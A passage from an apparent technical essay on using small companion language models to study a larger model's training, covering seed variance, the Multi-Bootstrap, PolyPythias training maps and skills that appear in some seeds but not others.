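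This is encouraging, but the datasets were very different. Models of any size should predict web text better after training on web pages than on scientific papers. DataDecide compares filtered versions of similar corpora, which is a harder test and closer to a companion experiment that changes a small part of the data.

To study individual training examples, Khaddaj and colleagues used data attribution, which gives each example a score for how much it helps or hurts a particular prediction. Adding up the scores of the examples in a training set gives a forecast of the model's loss on that prediction:

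predicted loss = τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₖ

Each τ is the score of one included example. The forecasts were checked by retraining models on random subsets and measuring the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses.

Khaddaj and colleagues made this check only with image classifiers. On ImageNet, scores from the largest classifier had a correlation of 0.21 with its actual results, and scores from classifiers up to 1,000 times smaller still reached 0.19. The small classifiers were almost as informative as the large one, but none predicted much about a single image. The researchers blame the low correlations on the limits of current attribution methods and random variation between training runs, and note that better methods might depend more on model size.

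For language models, they tested the scores indirectly by using them to select training data for the 760-million-parameter model. The selected data beat randomly chosen data whichever model provided the scores, but the benefit began to shrink once the scoring model's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's. A companion with hundreds of times less compute might therefore identify a useful source of data but poorly predict which documents within it matter most. The experiments also changed which data the models trained on without moving the same data to a different point in the run, so they don't test the example of early and late documents.

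### Copying the recipe or tuning the companion

A companion can't always follow the target's recipe exactly and also be well tuned. Even a good rule for converting the target's learning rate, such as µP, can leave a small model some way from its best settings. Lourie and colleagues' results suggest that this will hurt the smaller model's performance more than it would hurt the target's.

Thorough tuning can also make the companion a worse copy of the target's development, even as it makes it a better small model. Suppose the target's learning rate was slightly too high and its loss spiked several times. A companion tuned for the lowest loss would probably train smoothly, so nobody could use it to find out what the spikes did to the target.

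Tuning each condition separately also makes the two groups differ in more than their data. A developer choosing data for the next model should still tune the companions separately, as Wang and colleagues recommend, because the next model will be tuned to suit whichever data wins. But to find out what a bad batch did to an existing model, the developer should use the same settings in both groups, because that model would have had the same learning rate without the batch.

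For that second question, a reasonable compromise is to tune the companion once on the unmodified data and use those settings for both groups. The researcher can then repeat the comparison at slightly higher and lower learning rates. If the sign of the effect changes, the result is too fragile to apply to the target.

With ten seeds, two conditions and three learning rates, this takes 60 runs. For the 1-billion-parameter companions in the earlier cost example, all 60 would cost about $60,000 at 20 billion tokens each. If each run used the full corpus, together they would use 20% of the target's compute. The initial tuning is extra. If good settings are as common at 1 billion parameters as Lourie and colleagues found at 134 million, 14 random tries give a 99% chance of finding one, and on the full corpus they would use nearly 5% of the target's compute. Shorter tuning runs would use much less,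 but the best learning rate for a short run may be wrong for a long one.

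## Repeated runs: what MultiBERTs and PolyPythias show about seeds

The calculations in the last section assumed that a researcher knows how much results vary between seeds. Measuring that variation requires training the same model many times, and few groups have paid for it. The two main public collections are MultiBERTs, with 25 training runs of one model, and PolyPythias, with ten runs at each of five model sizes. The largest of these models has 410 million parameters, compared with 1 billion for the companions considered so far.

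### Twenty-five copies of BERT

BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns by filling in hidden words in a passage instead of predicting the next one. Researchers then fine-tune it for a task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the results in the thousands of papers on BERT come from a few published copies.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 new copies of BERT-Base, which has about 110 million parameters. The copies differed only in their initial weights and the order of their data. Each run took two million steps and about four and a half days on 16 of Google's own chips. For five of the runs, they also released 28 checkpoints, one every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and one every 100,000 after that. Researchers can't use the collection to study the start of training because it has no checkpoints from before step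 20,000.

The original BERT was slightly unusual compared with the 25 MultiBERTs copies. It did better than all of them at spotting duplicate questions and worse at answering questions about a passage. Chance may explain some of this, but the copies also trained for twice as many steps and on longer passages.

How much the seed matters depends heavily on the test. When Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned the MultiBERTs models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, two models with different pretraining seeds gave the same answer to 90.1% of ordinary test questions. Two fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model agreed on 93.6%, so changing the pretraining seed added only a little disagreement. On misleading sentence pairs unlike the training examples, agreement fell to 81.9% and 88.3%, and accuracy varied by almost 20 points with the pretraining seed. Safety tests often put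 a model in unfamiliar situations, so a companion study will probably need more seeds for safety tests than for tests of ordinary skills.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

A score averaged over several seeds is uncertain for two reasons. Other seeds might have done better or worse, and so might the same models on other questions. Sellam and colleagues devised the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both. Suppose that three seeds answer four questions, with 1 for a correct answer:

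| Question | Seed A | Seed B | Seed C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average is 8/12, or 67%. To see how far it might be off, the researcher repeats these steps:

1. Draw three seeds at random, allowing repeats, for example A, A and B.
2. Draw four questions in the same way, for example 1, 1, 2 and 4.
3. Average the results for the drawn seeds on the drawn questions. Here A gets everything right both times and B gets three out of four, so the average is 11/12, or 92%.

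After about a thousand rounds, the researcher sorts the averages and drops the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is a 95% interval. In this example it runs from 25% to 100%, which is too wide to be informative, as expected with only three seeds and four questions. Redrawing only the questions would give 42% to 92%, and redrawing only the seeds would give 50% to 100%. Both intervals are too narrow because each leaves out one source of random variation.

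The method also needs a reasonable number of seeds. The proof that it works applies to large samples, and resampling can only reuse the runs that were trained, so the interval tends to be too narrow when there are very few seeds.

To compare two training methods, the researcher computes the difference between their averages in every round. The share of rounds in which the difference has the wrong sign is the p-value, a measure of how easily chance could have produced the result. If each treated model started from one of the untreated models, every round should use the same seeds for both groups, so that much of the variation specific to each seed cancels out.

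The gain can be large. If results in both groups have a standard deviation of σ across seeds, and matched results have a correlation of ρ, the difference within one pair has a standard deviation of

σ√(2(1 − ρ))

The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.41σ if the runs are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 0.63σ if ρ is 0.8, so a researcher would need five times as many unmatched runs to get the same precision. Sellam and colleagues compared five of their models after one million and two million steps. Accuracy on sentence judgements rose from 83.7% to 84.4%. The gain was only 0.7 points, but its p-value was below 0.001.

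A developer can set up companion runs this way by saving a checkpoint just before the event under study, then continuing from it once with the event and once without. Runs that compare the early and late batches of bad documents in the last section are harder to match, because they split at the earlier batch and have most of training to drift apart.

### Gender bias in one copy and in 25

Sellam and colleagues tried the method on a test of gender bias. Each sentence in the test mentions somebody by occupation and contains a pronoun, and a system built on BERT has to decide whether the pronoun refers to that person. The bias score is a correlation across 60 occupations, and it is high if the system links "she" more readily to occupations where a larger share of US workers are women.

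The 25 copies were almost equally accurate, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but their bias scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Some of that variation came from training the small pronoun classifier on top of BERT, so the team trained five classifiers for each copy and averaged their bias scores. The averages still had a standard deviation of 0.11 across copies, compared with the 0.05 expected if the pretraining seed made no difference.

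They then trained every copy for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average bias score fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001).

A researcher with only one or two copies could easily have missed this. In a closer look with 25 classifiers per copy, seed 0 had a bias score of 0.368 and seed 1 had 0.571, a difference larger than the average effect of the extra training with swapped pronouns. If that training had lowered seed 1's score by the average amount, seed 1 would have ended at about 0.41, still above the untreated seed 0. Anyone who compared the treated seed 1 with the untreated seed 0 would have concluded that swapping the pronouns made the bias worse.

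The team also trained 25 more models on the altered text from the start of pretraining to test whether this worked better. Their average bias score was 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models given the altered text only at the end. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers would have reported as a clear success. Resampling the occupations as well raised the p-value to 0.132.

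More seeds alone would probably not have settled the question. Even when the team resampled only the occupations, the p-value was 0.053, so 60 occupations were too few to establish a difference of this size. A companion study with ten seeds and few test prompts for deception could have the same problem, and writing more prompts would take far fewer resources than training more models.

### Ten seeds at five sizes

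MultiBERTs has only one size of model, so it can't show whether seeds matter equally in small and large ones. PolyPythias, by van der Wal and colleagues, covers models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, all of which predict the next token, as chatbots do. It adds 45 new runs to the original Pythia models, making ten runs at each size, all trained on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of English text. Each new run followed Pythia's schedule of 154 checkpoints, for a total of about 7,000.

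By the 6ND rule, the 50 runs took about 1.2 × 10²² operations, or around $105,000 at the price and processor speed assumed earlier. The real cost would be higher, because very small models use processors inefficiently. Models of every size trained on the same number of tokens, so the largest got about 730 per parameter and the smallest about 21,000.

Scores were generally similar across seeds, but the answers behind them were not. The team compared the answers of each new run with those of the original run using Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

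κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25%, two runs chose the same answer to about 78% of the questions at the peak and about 63% later. A companion could therefore predict the target's overall accuracy well without reliably predicting which questions it will get right.

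The models agreed with one another most when they had learned least. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that at step 1,000 the models were all giving the same wrong default answers. A run's agreement with its own final answers reached about 0.5 at step 1,000, stayed there until step 10,000 and then rose until the end, as each run settled on its own answers.

### Agreement, divergence and partial agreement

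Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked at the same models more finely. Instead of comparing answers, they compared the probabilities that two runs gave to every possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p and q are the two runs' probabilities for a token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the runs make identical predictions. With five seeds at each size, they found four stages:

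| Steps | Difference between seeds | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | small and steady | giving every token about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | falls sharply | learning how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | rises sharply | starting to use the context |
| 2,000 onwards | falls slowly, mainly in larger models | refining their use of context |

The loss fell throughout, so all the runs were improving during the third stage even as they became less alike. Models can evidently begin using context in many ways, whereas there is only one correct set of word frequencies to learn. The last stage begins at about the time models form induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may help to stabilise training, though the only evidence is that the two happen together. The learning rate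 was also still rising during the first three stages, which may have affected their timing.

The last stage matters most for upward transfer. Runs of larger models became similar again faster, while runs of the smallest ended training about as different from one another as they had been at the start. What a 14-million-parameter model learns may therefore depend more on its seed than what a bigger model learns. Predictions were most consistent across runs for common words and grammatical words such as "the" and "of". For rare words, they differed more at the end of training than at the start.

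Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar pattern on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the last two stages also appeared in MultiBERTs. Their main measurements used only 4,662 tokens of English text, which is enough to show the broad stages but not much to support conclusions about rare words.

### How similar are the histories of different sizes?

van der Wal and colleagues also examined the models' internal features. At each checkpoint they trained probes, which are small classifiers that try to read information from those features. The seven probing tasks included finding parts of speech, recognising names and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative.

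The team recorded how accurate each probe was, how compactly the features encoded the information, and how far the probe's direction had turned since the previous checkpoint. They combined each model's results for all tasks and checkpoints into one series, then correlated the series between model sizes. The average correlations were 0.99 for accuracy, 0.98 for compactness and 0.94 for the change in direction. They conclude that the stability of features in small models strongly predicts their stability in larger ones.

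These correlations are less impressive than they look, because two histories can correlate highly whenever both mostly rise. Take two invented models tested at ten checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Smaller model | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 80 |

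The smaller model learns at half the speed and reaches its final score at checkpoint 9 instead of checkpoint 5, but the correlation is still 0.88. Joining the scores from several tasks into one series can raise it further, since some tasks are easier than others for every model. The correlation for the change in direction has another likely cause. Van der Wal and colleagues note that this measure roughly follows the learning rate, which rose and fell on the same schedule for every model size.

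The timing itself is better evidence. At all five sizes, the probes began to improve around step 1,000 and came close to their final level around step 10,000. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy on the test questions dropped in every size except the largest, and it dropped most in the smallest models. A 14-million-parameter companion would have been a fair guide to the 410-million-parameter model for the first 7% of the run but misleading after that.

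A single run of each model can't establish even the early similarity. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared one 14-million-parameter Pythia model with one 410-million-parameter model and found that attention heads involved in resolving ambiguous words appeared on similar schedules. Because this similarity might have been a coincidence of the two seeds, the study then applied the same analysis to the small model's nine extra seeds at all 154 checkpoints.

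### Two runs that went wrong

Two of the ten largest models, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in their loss and finished with unusually low scores. None of the 40 smaller models showed this pattern. If every run had been equally likely to fail, the chance of both failures being among the ten largest models would have been only about 4%, so instability probably depends on size. But ten runs are too few to estimate the failure rate at that size precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

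To describe what went wrong, van der Wal and colleagues drew a training map for each run. They computed 14 statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their average size and how much they varied, and fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics. In such a model, a run moves between a few states that nobody can observe directly, and each state makes some values of the statistics more likely than others. The training map is the most likely sequence of states given the statistics.

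A normal run went through the five states, numbered 0 to 4, in order. The two failed runs entered state 2 too early, never reached state 3, and jumped back to earlier states. They departed from the usual sequence well before their scores fell. This suggests that a developer could spot trouble in the weights before it showed up in any test.

The team next asked whether a map could predict a run's final score. They counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state and fitted a weighted sum:

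score = w₀c₀ + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + w₄c₄

Here c₀ to c₄ are the counts and w₀ to w₄ are the fitted weights. R² is the share of the variation in scores between the ten runs that the formula accounts for. PolyPythias also uses the states fitted on each smaller size to draw maps of the 410-million-parameter runs.

| States fitted on | R² for runs of the same size | R² for the 410M runs |
|---|---|---|
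| 14M | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 31M | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| 70M | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| 160M | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 410M | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The two failed runs account for most of the apparently excellent upward transfer in the last column, which shows up from every size except the smallest. In standard deviations from the average, the formula's values for the 410-million-parameter runs are close to 0.4 for all eight stable runs and close to −0.6 (seed 3) and −2.8 (seed 4) for the failed runs. Seed 4 alone accounts for about four fifths of the variation. A rule that gave one score to the stable runs and a separate score to each failed run would do about as well as the maps.

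A high R² is also easy to get from so few runs. Every run has the same number of checkpoints, so only four of the five counts can vary freely. With four free counts and ten runs, even random scores would give an average R² of about 0.44. The 0.75 for the smallest models is much weaker evidence than it seems, and van der Wal and colleagues treat only the 410-million-parameter maps as predictive.

The small models supplied the definitions of the states, but the team chose the formula's weights using the larger models' final scores, so the last column is not a forecast in the scaling-ladder sense either. The maps also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to be reliable. By then 84% of the training compute has been used, so stopping a bad run at that point would save at most 16%.

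The maps do show that states learned from small, healthy models can be used to distinguish an unhealthy larger run from a healthy one. This result is useful for monitoring, but it would be more convincing with a new set of runs and a formula fixed in advance.

The timing results from the maps are less encouraging. This table shows the average step (in thousands) at which runs changed state, and how much it varied between seeds. It excludes the two failed runs.

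| Size | State 0 to 1 | State 1 to 2 | State 2 to 3 | State 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

In the four smaller sizes, the timing of each change varied little between seeds. Using that small variation as the margin of error for the largest model would have made the margin far too narrow. The change from state 1 to state 2 came earlier as models grew from 31 to 160 million parameters, then later again at 410 million. This pattern may come partly from the method. The team fitted the states separately for each size, so state 2 in one size needn't correspond to state 2 in another, and the failed runs helped to define the states at 410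 million.

These comparisons cover a 29-fold range of model sizes, while the earlier cost example had a 300-fold gap between companion and target. The original Pythia suite includes single runs of up to 12 billion parameters on the same data, so a researcher could test predictions from the small models on a much larger one without training anything new.

### Starting weights or order of the data?

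A new seed in PolyPythias changes both the initial weights and the data order, so the main results can't separate their effects. The release includes six extra runs at 160 million parameters, three that change only the data order and three that change only the initial weights. These runs help separate the two effects, but a standard deviation estimated from three runs is typically off by about half, and the effects may differ at other sizes.

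Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, isolated the initial weights in a much larger model. They trained ten copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on 210 billion tokens in exactly the same order. By the 6ND rule this took about seven times as much compute as all of PolyPythias. They saved 21 checkpoints per run and measured how much scores varied:

| Benchmark | Questions | Average final score | Standard deviation between seeds | Margin of error from the choice of questions |
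|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | ± 0.93 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | ± 2.74 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | ± 3.98 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | ± 8.30 |

The last column is a 95% margin, so it should be compared with about twice the standard deviation across seeds. On ARC-Challenge, the seed accounts for 1.6 points by this measure and the limited set of questions for 2.7. Initial weights alone therefore make a real difference at 7 billion parameters, but on these benchmarks it is smaller than the uncertainty from the limited set of questions.

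Madaan and colleagues argue that the variation between seeds is closer to what a developer needs to choose between two datasets. The models trained on each dataset answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores. This seems right for a developer who cares about the benchmark's existing questions. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is biased or deceptive cares about situations outside the test, so should also resample the questions, as the Multi-Bootstrap does.

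They also recommend measures such as the probability of the predicted answer, because the ratio of the average to the standard deviation is much higher for these than for ordinary scores. But a measure can also have a high ratio because it isn't detecting anything and so barely varies. On the standard version of MMLU, the ten models scored 25.9%, hardly better than guessing, and the ratio was still 52.

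Other experiments found more variation. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds, and reports that many benchmark scores varied greatly. The scores still varied greatly in a follow-up that fixed the data order and changed only the initial weights. HellaSwag was relatively stable there too, so both sets of experiments suggest that it is a good test for small runs. Neither shows the effect of data order alone.

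For models too large to train repeatedly, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much the score fluctuates over the last few checkpoints of a single run. This takes almost no extra compute and gives some idea of how noisy a benchmark is, but it can't detect persistent differences between runs. Each copy of BERT might have had a steady bias score over its last few checkpoints, even though the scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds.

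### Other collections, and whether larger models vary less

A researcher who wants to study repeated runs today has a few collections to choose from:

| Collection | Parameters | Runs | Checkpoints per run | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 110 million | 25 | 28 for five of the runs | yes |
| Mistral GPT-2 | 124 and 355 million | 10 in total | 600 | yes |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million | 10 per size | 154 | yes |
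| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 | 21 | no |
| DataDecide | 4 million to 1 billion | 3 per size and corpus | varies | yes |

The Mistral project at Stanford University (unrelated to the French company) saved the most checkpoints per run, but it has only ten runs across two sizes, so it provides little evidence about the effect of seeds. The Llama-2-7B models would be the most useful for questions about modern chatbots, but their checkpoints are not public. DataDecide has by far the most runs, spread thinly over 25 corpora. Marin's Delphi suite includes some runs repeated with different seeds at larger sizes.

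Ten seeds are enough to estimate an average fairly well but give only a rough idea of the variation. If results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be from 0.7 to 1.8 times the one measured in ten runs. With 25 runs, the range narrows to between 0.8 and 1.4 times.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, combined several of these collections to find out whether seeds disagree less in larger models. They pooled the predictions of runs that differed only in their seed and compared losses:

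disagreement = average loss of the single runs − loss of their pooled prediction

If two runs each have a loss of 2.40 and their pooled prediction has a loss of 2.35, their disagreement is 0.05. It would be zero if both runs made the same predictions. In Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, disagreement fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent between about 0.14 and 0.20, so a model ten times as large had 27% to 37% less disagreement between seeds. The rest of the avoidable loss fell faster, so disagreement made up a larger share of the avoidable loss in larger models.

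Runs disagreed more on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and mathematical proofs, as BERT runs did on misleading sentences. Runs that had shared more of their training before separating disagreed less. This supports using matched companions to measure the effect of one event, but it means that branches from a single checkpoint can't show the full range of results that new seeds would produce.

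If the trend continued from a 1-billion-parameter companion to a 300-billion-parameter target, disagreement between seeds would fall to between a third and a half of its level in the companion. The companион runs would then overstate how much the target's ordinary predictions depend on its seed. They could still understate the risk of a run failing, since the only PolyPythias runs that failed were at the largest size.

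## Skills that appear in some seeds and not in others

Most of the seed differences in the last section, such as the spread of bias scores across copies of BERT, were matters of degree. For other properties, the results are bimodal, meaning they fall into two separate clusters, often because some runs learned a skill and others did not. If five of ten runs score 90% and five score 0%, the average of 45% describes none of them, and a researcher who trains a single companion sees only one of the two outcomes.

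### Two hundred runs at each size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add long numbers. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40, so a model could pass only by learning a method that works on numbers longer than any it had seen. The models wrote each answer backwards, starting with the units digit, and got hints about which digits to line up. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. A run took at most six hours on one processor, so the team could run 200 seeds at each model size.

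All the models trained until they had learned the practice problems. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups on the longer problems, one that failed almost completely and one that did well.

This split may explain why some skills seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Researchers have argued for years about such jumps. Some think a model must reach a certain size before it can learn the skill, and others think the jump is an artefact of harsh scoring. Zhao and colleagues propose that the chance of learning the skill rises gradually with size, while each individual run either learns it or doesn't. Here is an invented example in which a successful run scores 80% and a failed one scores 0%:

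| Parameters | Chance of success | Average of many runs | Most common score | One run per size | Another run per size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 10% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2M | 30% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 4M | 60% | 48% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 8M | 80% | 64% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 16M | 95% | 76% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Someone who plotted only the fifth column would conclude that the skill requires 8 million parameters, while someone who plotted only the last column would see the skill appear, disappear and return. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because the same number produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes.

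The addition results followed this pattern, with the most common score jumping at a particular size while the average score and the share of runs scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where highly successful runs suddenly appeared. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the smallest depth at which a model can learn the skill at all. Most runs didn't succeed until the models were larger. So if all ten companions lack a skill, they may be too small to learn it with any seed, or just large enough to learn it occasionally.

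A larger model isn't always more likely to learn a skill. Zhao and colleagues trained models to count upwards from one number to another, with 250 seeds per size. As they widened a four-layer model, the average score fell and then recovered. The successful runs kept improving as the model widened, so the dip came entirely from a lower chance of success.

### Why a continuous measure doesn't remove the clusters

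Exact-match scoring can exaggerate small differences. A model that gets each of 40 digits right with probability 0.90 gets the whole answer right 1.5% of the time, while one with probability 0.99 per digit gets it right 67% of the time. Two runs that differ only slightly could therefore look like a failure and a success.

To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, and averaged this over the test problems:

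error = average of max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ)

L₁ to Lₖ are the losses on the k tokens of one correct answer. This error changes smoothly with the weights, so it has no cut-off that could create a gap between runs. The runs still formed two clusters, most visibly at sizes where roughly as many runs succeeded as failed.

Results on a continuous measure can still cluster in two groups. If the failed runs give a very low probability to at least one digit of nearly every long answer and the successful runs don't, few results will lie in between. An average over all the digits could hide a single digit with a very low probability.

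### Eighty restarts of a language model

Pretraining a language model 80 times costs too much for most groups, so Zhao and colleagues started from two finished models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. In each, they replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model further on a mix of news text and MMLU exam questions. They repeated this with 80 sets of random weights.

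When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the copies split into one cluster near zero and another at or above 25%, the score from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. The larger model's copies already formed a single cluster around or above the guessing level at 10%.

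The smaller model's two clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, where a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001), but the ordinary training loss had one smooth peak across the 80 copies. Lourie and colleagues rely on the assumption that equal losses mean equal abilities. This may be a good approximation for broad abilities, but here models whose training losses formed a single group split into two groups, one of which could not answer multiple-choice questions.

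The experiment repaired 80 copies of one pretrained model rather than pretraining 80 models. Every copy kept the same lower layers, including any chance effects from their original training, so the results can't show how often models trained from scratch would differ in whether they learn the skill. Learning the skill also mostly meant relearning an answer format.

Extra training, rather than size, may account for some of the larger model's reliability, since it went through the data five times and the smaller model twice. The larger model's results also form a single cluster only when measured by accuracy, and separate into several when measured by loss.

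Zhao and colleagues trained simple language models from scratch on artificial English sentences, with 80 seeds per setting. The models had to turn statements into questions, and every training example fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. For "The dog that can swim has eaten", the first rule gives "Can the dog that swim has eaten?", while the second gives the correct question, "Has the dog that can swim eaten?"

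On test sentences that distinguish the rules, three-layer models clustered around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. A researcher with only three-layer companions would have wrongly expected the larger model to be mediocre.

### The same skill at different steps

Zhao and colleagues compared finished models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when a skill appears during training, using the public PolyPythias checkpoints, which cover ten seeds at each of five model sizes.

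The main test was a single prompt containing a string followed by a copy of it without the last token. A model passes if it assigns the missing token the highest probability. To find the first checkpoint that passed, Baherwani and colleagues tested one in the middle of the run, kept the half in which the answer changed from wrong to right, and repeated. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. The search works only if a model keeps the skill once it has it, and they report checking that this was so.

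At the smaller sizes, some runs learned to complete the string, at widely varying steps, and others never did. All ten runs learned it at 160 million parameters, as did all ten at 410 million. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Three more prompts, which involved completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people receives something, showed the same general trends. The last skill was often missing from most seeds even in models of about 124 million parameters.

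The team then looked at what changed inside a model when it acquired a skill. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that passed and recorded how strongly each head attended to each token. Next they copied these attention patterns, one head at a time, into the previous checkpoint, leaving that checkpoint's weights unchanged. Copying the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. In the string test, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token the model had to copy, and the model needed both heads.

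This is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint could already do most of the task and mainly failed to attend to the right tokens. It is weaker evidence about why seeds differ. Baherwani and colleagues picked the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the final test. They also copied patterns between checkpoints of one run, not from a run that learned the skill to one that never did.

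Their experiments with artificial data suggest a reason for the differences. In one task, each of 16 output bits depended on three of 16 input bits, and a one-layer model had to learn which three out of 560 possible sets. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped suddenly each time the model found the right inputs for another output. Models trained from different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times. When the researchers pushed the model's attention towards the correct inputs, it learned the whole task almost at once.

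The random order matters for companions because many developmental questions are about the order in which a model learns skills. If two skills are about equally hard to find, a companion may by chance learn them in the opposite order from the target. More attention heads also sped up learning in these tasks, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. A companion usually has fewer heads than its target, so it may find such patterns later.

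One prompt is a narrow test of a skill. Baherwani and colleagues used single prompts because the step at which a model learned to solve a task varied from prompt to prompt. In an appendix, they tested several copying prompts on the 410-million-parameter models and included only the runs that solved all of them. The appendix lists seven of the ten runs, so the other three apparently failed at least one prompt, though all ten had passed the main test. The study covers only elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

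### How the same runs can look consistent

Van der Wal and colleagues concluded from the same runs that training is highly consistent across seeds and sizes, and suggested that core language functions emerge at a consistent stage whatever the seed. The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles imply, because most of the evidence for consistency comes from averages over many questions.

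Suppose that a benchmark tests 400 unrelated skills and that each run has a 50% chance of learning each one. The standard deviation of a run's total score is then

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points, so about 95% of runs score between 45% and 55%. Yet any two runs have the same outcome on only about half the skills, no more than chance would give. Timing works the same way. If each skill appears at a random step between 1,000 and 10,000, every run's average climbs steadily over that period, although nobody could predict when a particular skill will arrive.

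Real skills are less independent than those in this example. In PolyPythias, individual answers agree moderately between runs, more than in this example but less than in identical runs. A fault that affects the whole model, such as the loss spikes in two of the largest runs, changes many skills at once and shows up in the average.

The stages that van der Wal and colleagues describe are also long, with one lasting from step 1,000 to step 10,000. A skill that appears at step 2,000 in one run and step 8,000 in another falls within that stage both times, but the second run needs four times as much text to learn it.

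Some components of a skill emerge at about the same training step across seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* found that heads attending to the previous token, one of the two ingredients of the string-copying skill, emerged at around step 1,000 across the seeds it tested, and somewhat earlier in larger models. Their position in the network varied more. A component that is useful by itself can evidently emerge at a consistent time even when the skill that depends on it does not.

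The few results from larger models also show stable averages alongside less stable details. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a short first stage of training on an artificial bracket language helps a 3-billion-parameter model. Across three seeds, the average score rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, while the effect on BLiMP, a grammar test, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. Any one of these seeds would have given about the right average gain but might have given the wrong sign for the effect on grammar.

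Most individual skills may still vary little. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), a study of how models learn one type of noun phrase, compared three seeds on 3,264 combinations of grammatical test and training setup. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical gap between the best and worst seed was only 0.02, though it exceeded 0.16 in a tenth of the cases. Three seeds are too few to rule out rare outcomes, because an outcome that occurs in 10% of runs has a 73% chance of appearing in none of the three.

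Behavioural traits may vary more between seeds than knowledge does. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models with three seeds and measured human-like cognitive biases. For some biases, scores were near zero with certain seeds and much higher with others, while MMLU scores varied somewhat less. The average over the seeds was still a useful estimate of the overall pattern of bias.

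### Whether the timing can be predicted

If the arrival of a skill is partly random, a researcher might still be able to predict its typical timing. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits a formula for when induction heads form:

U = e^α × B^β × C^γ

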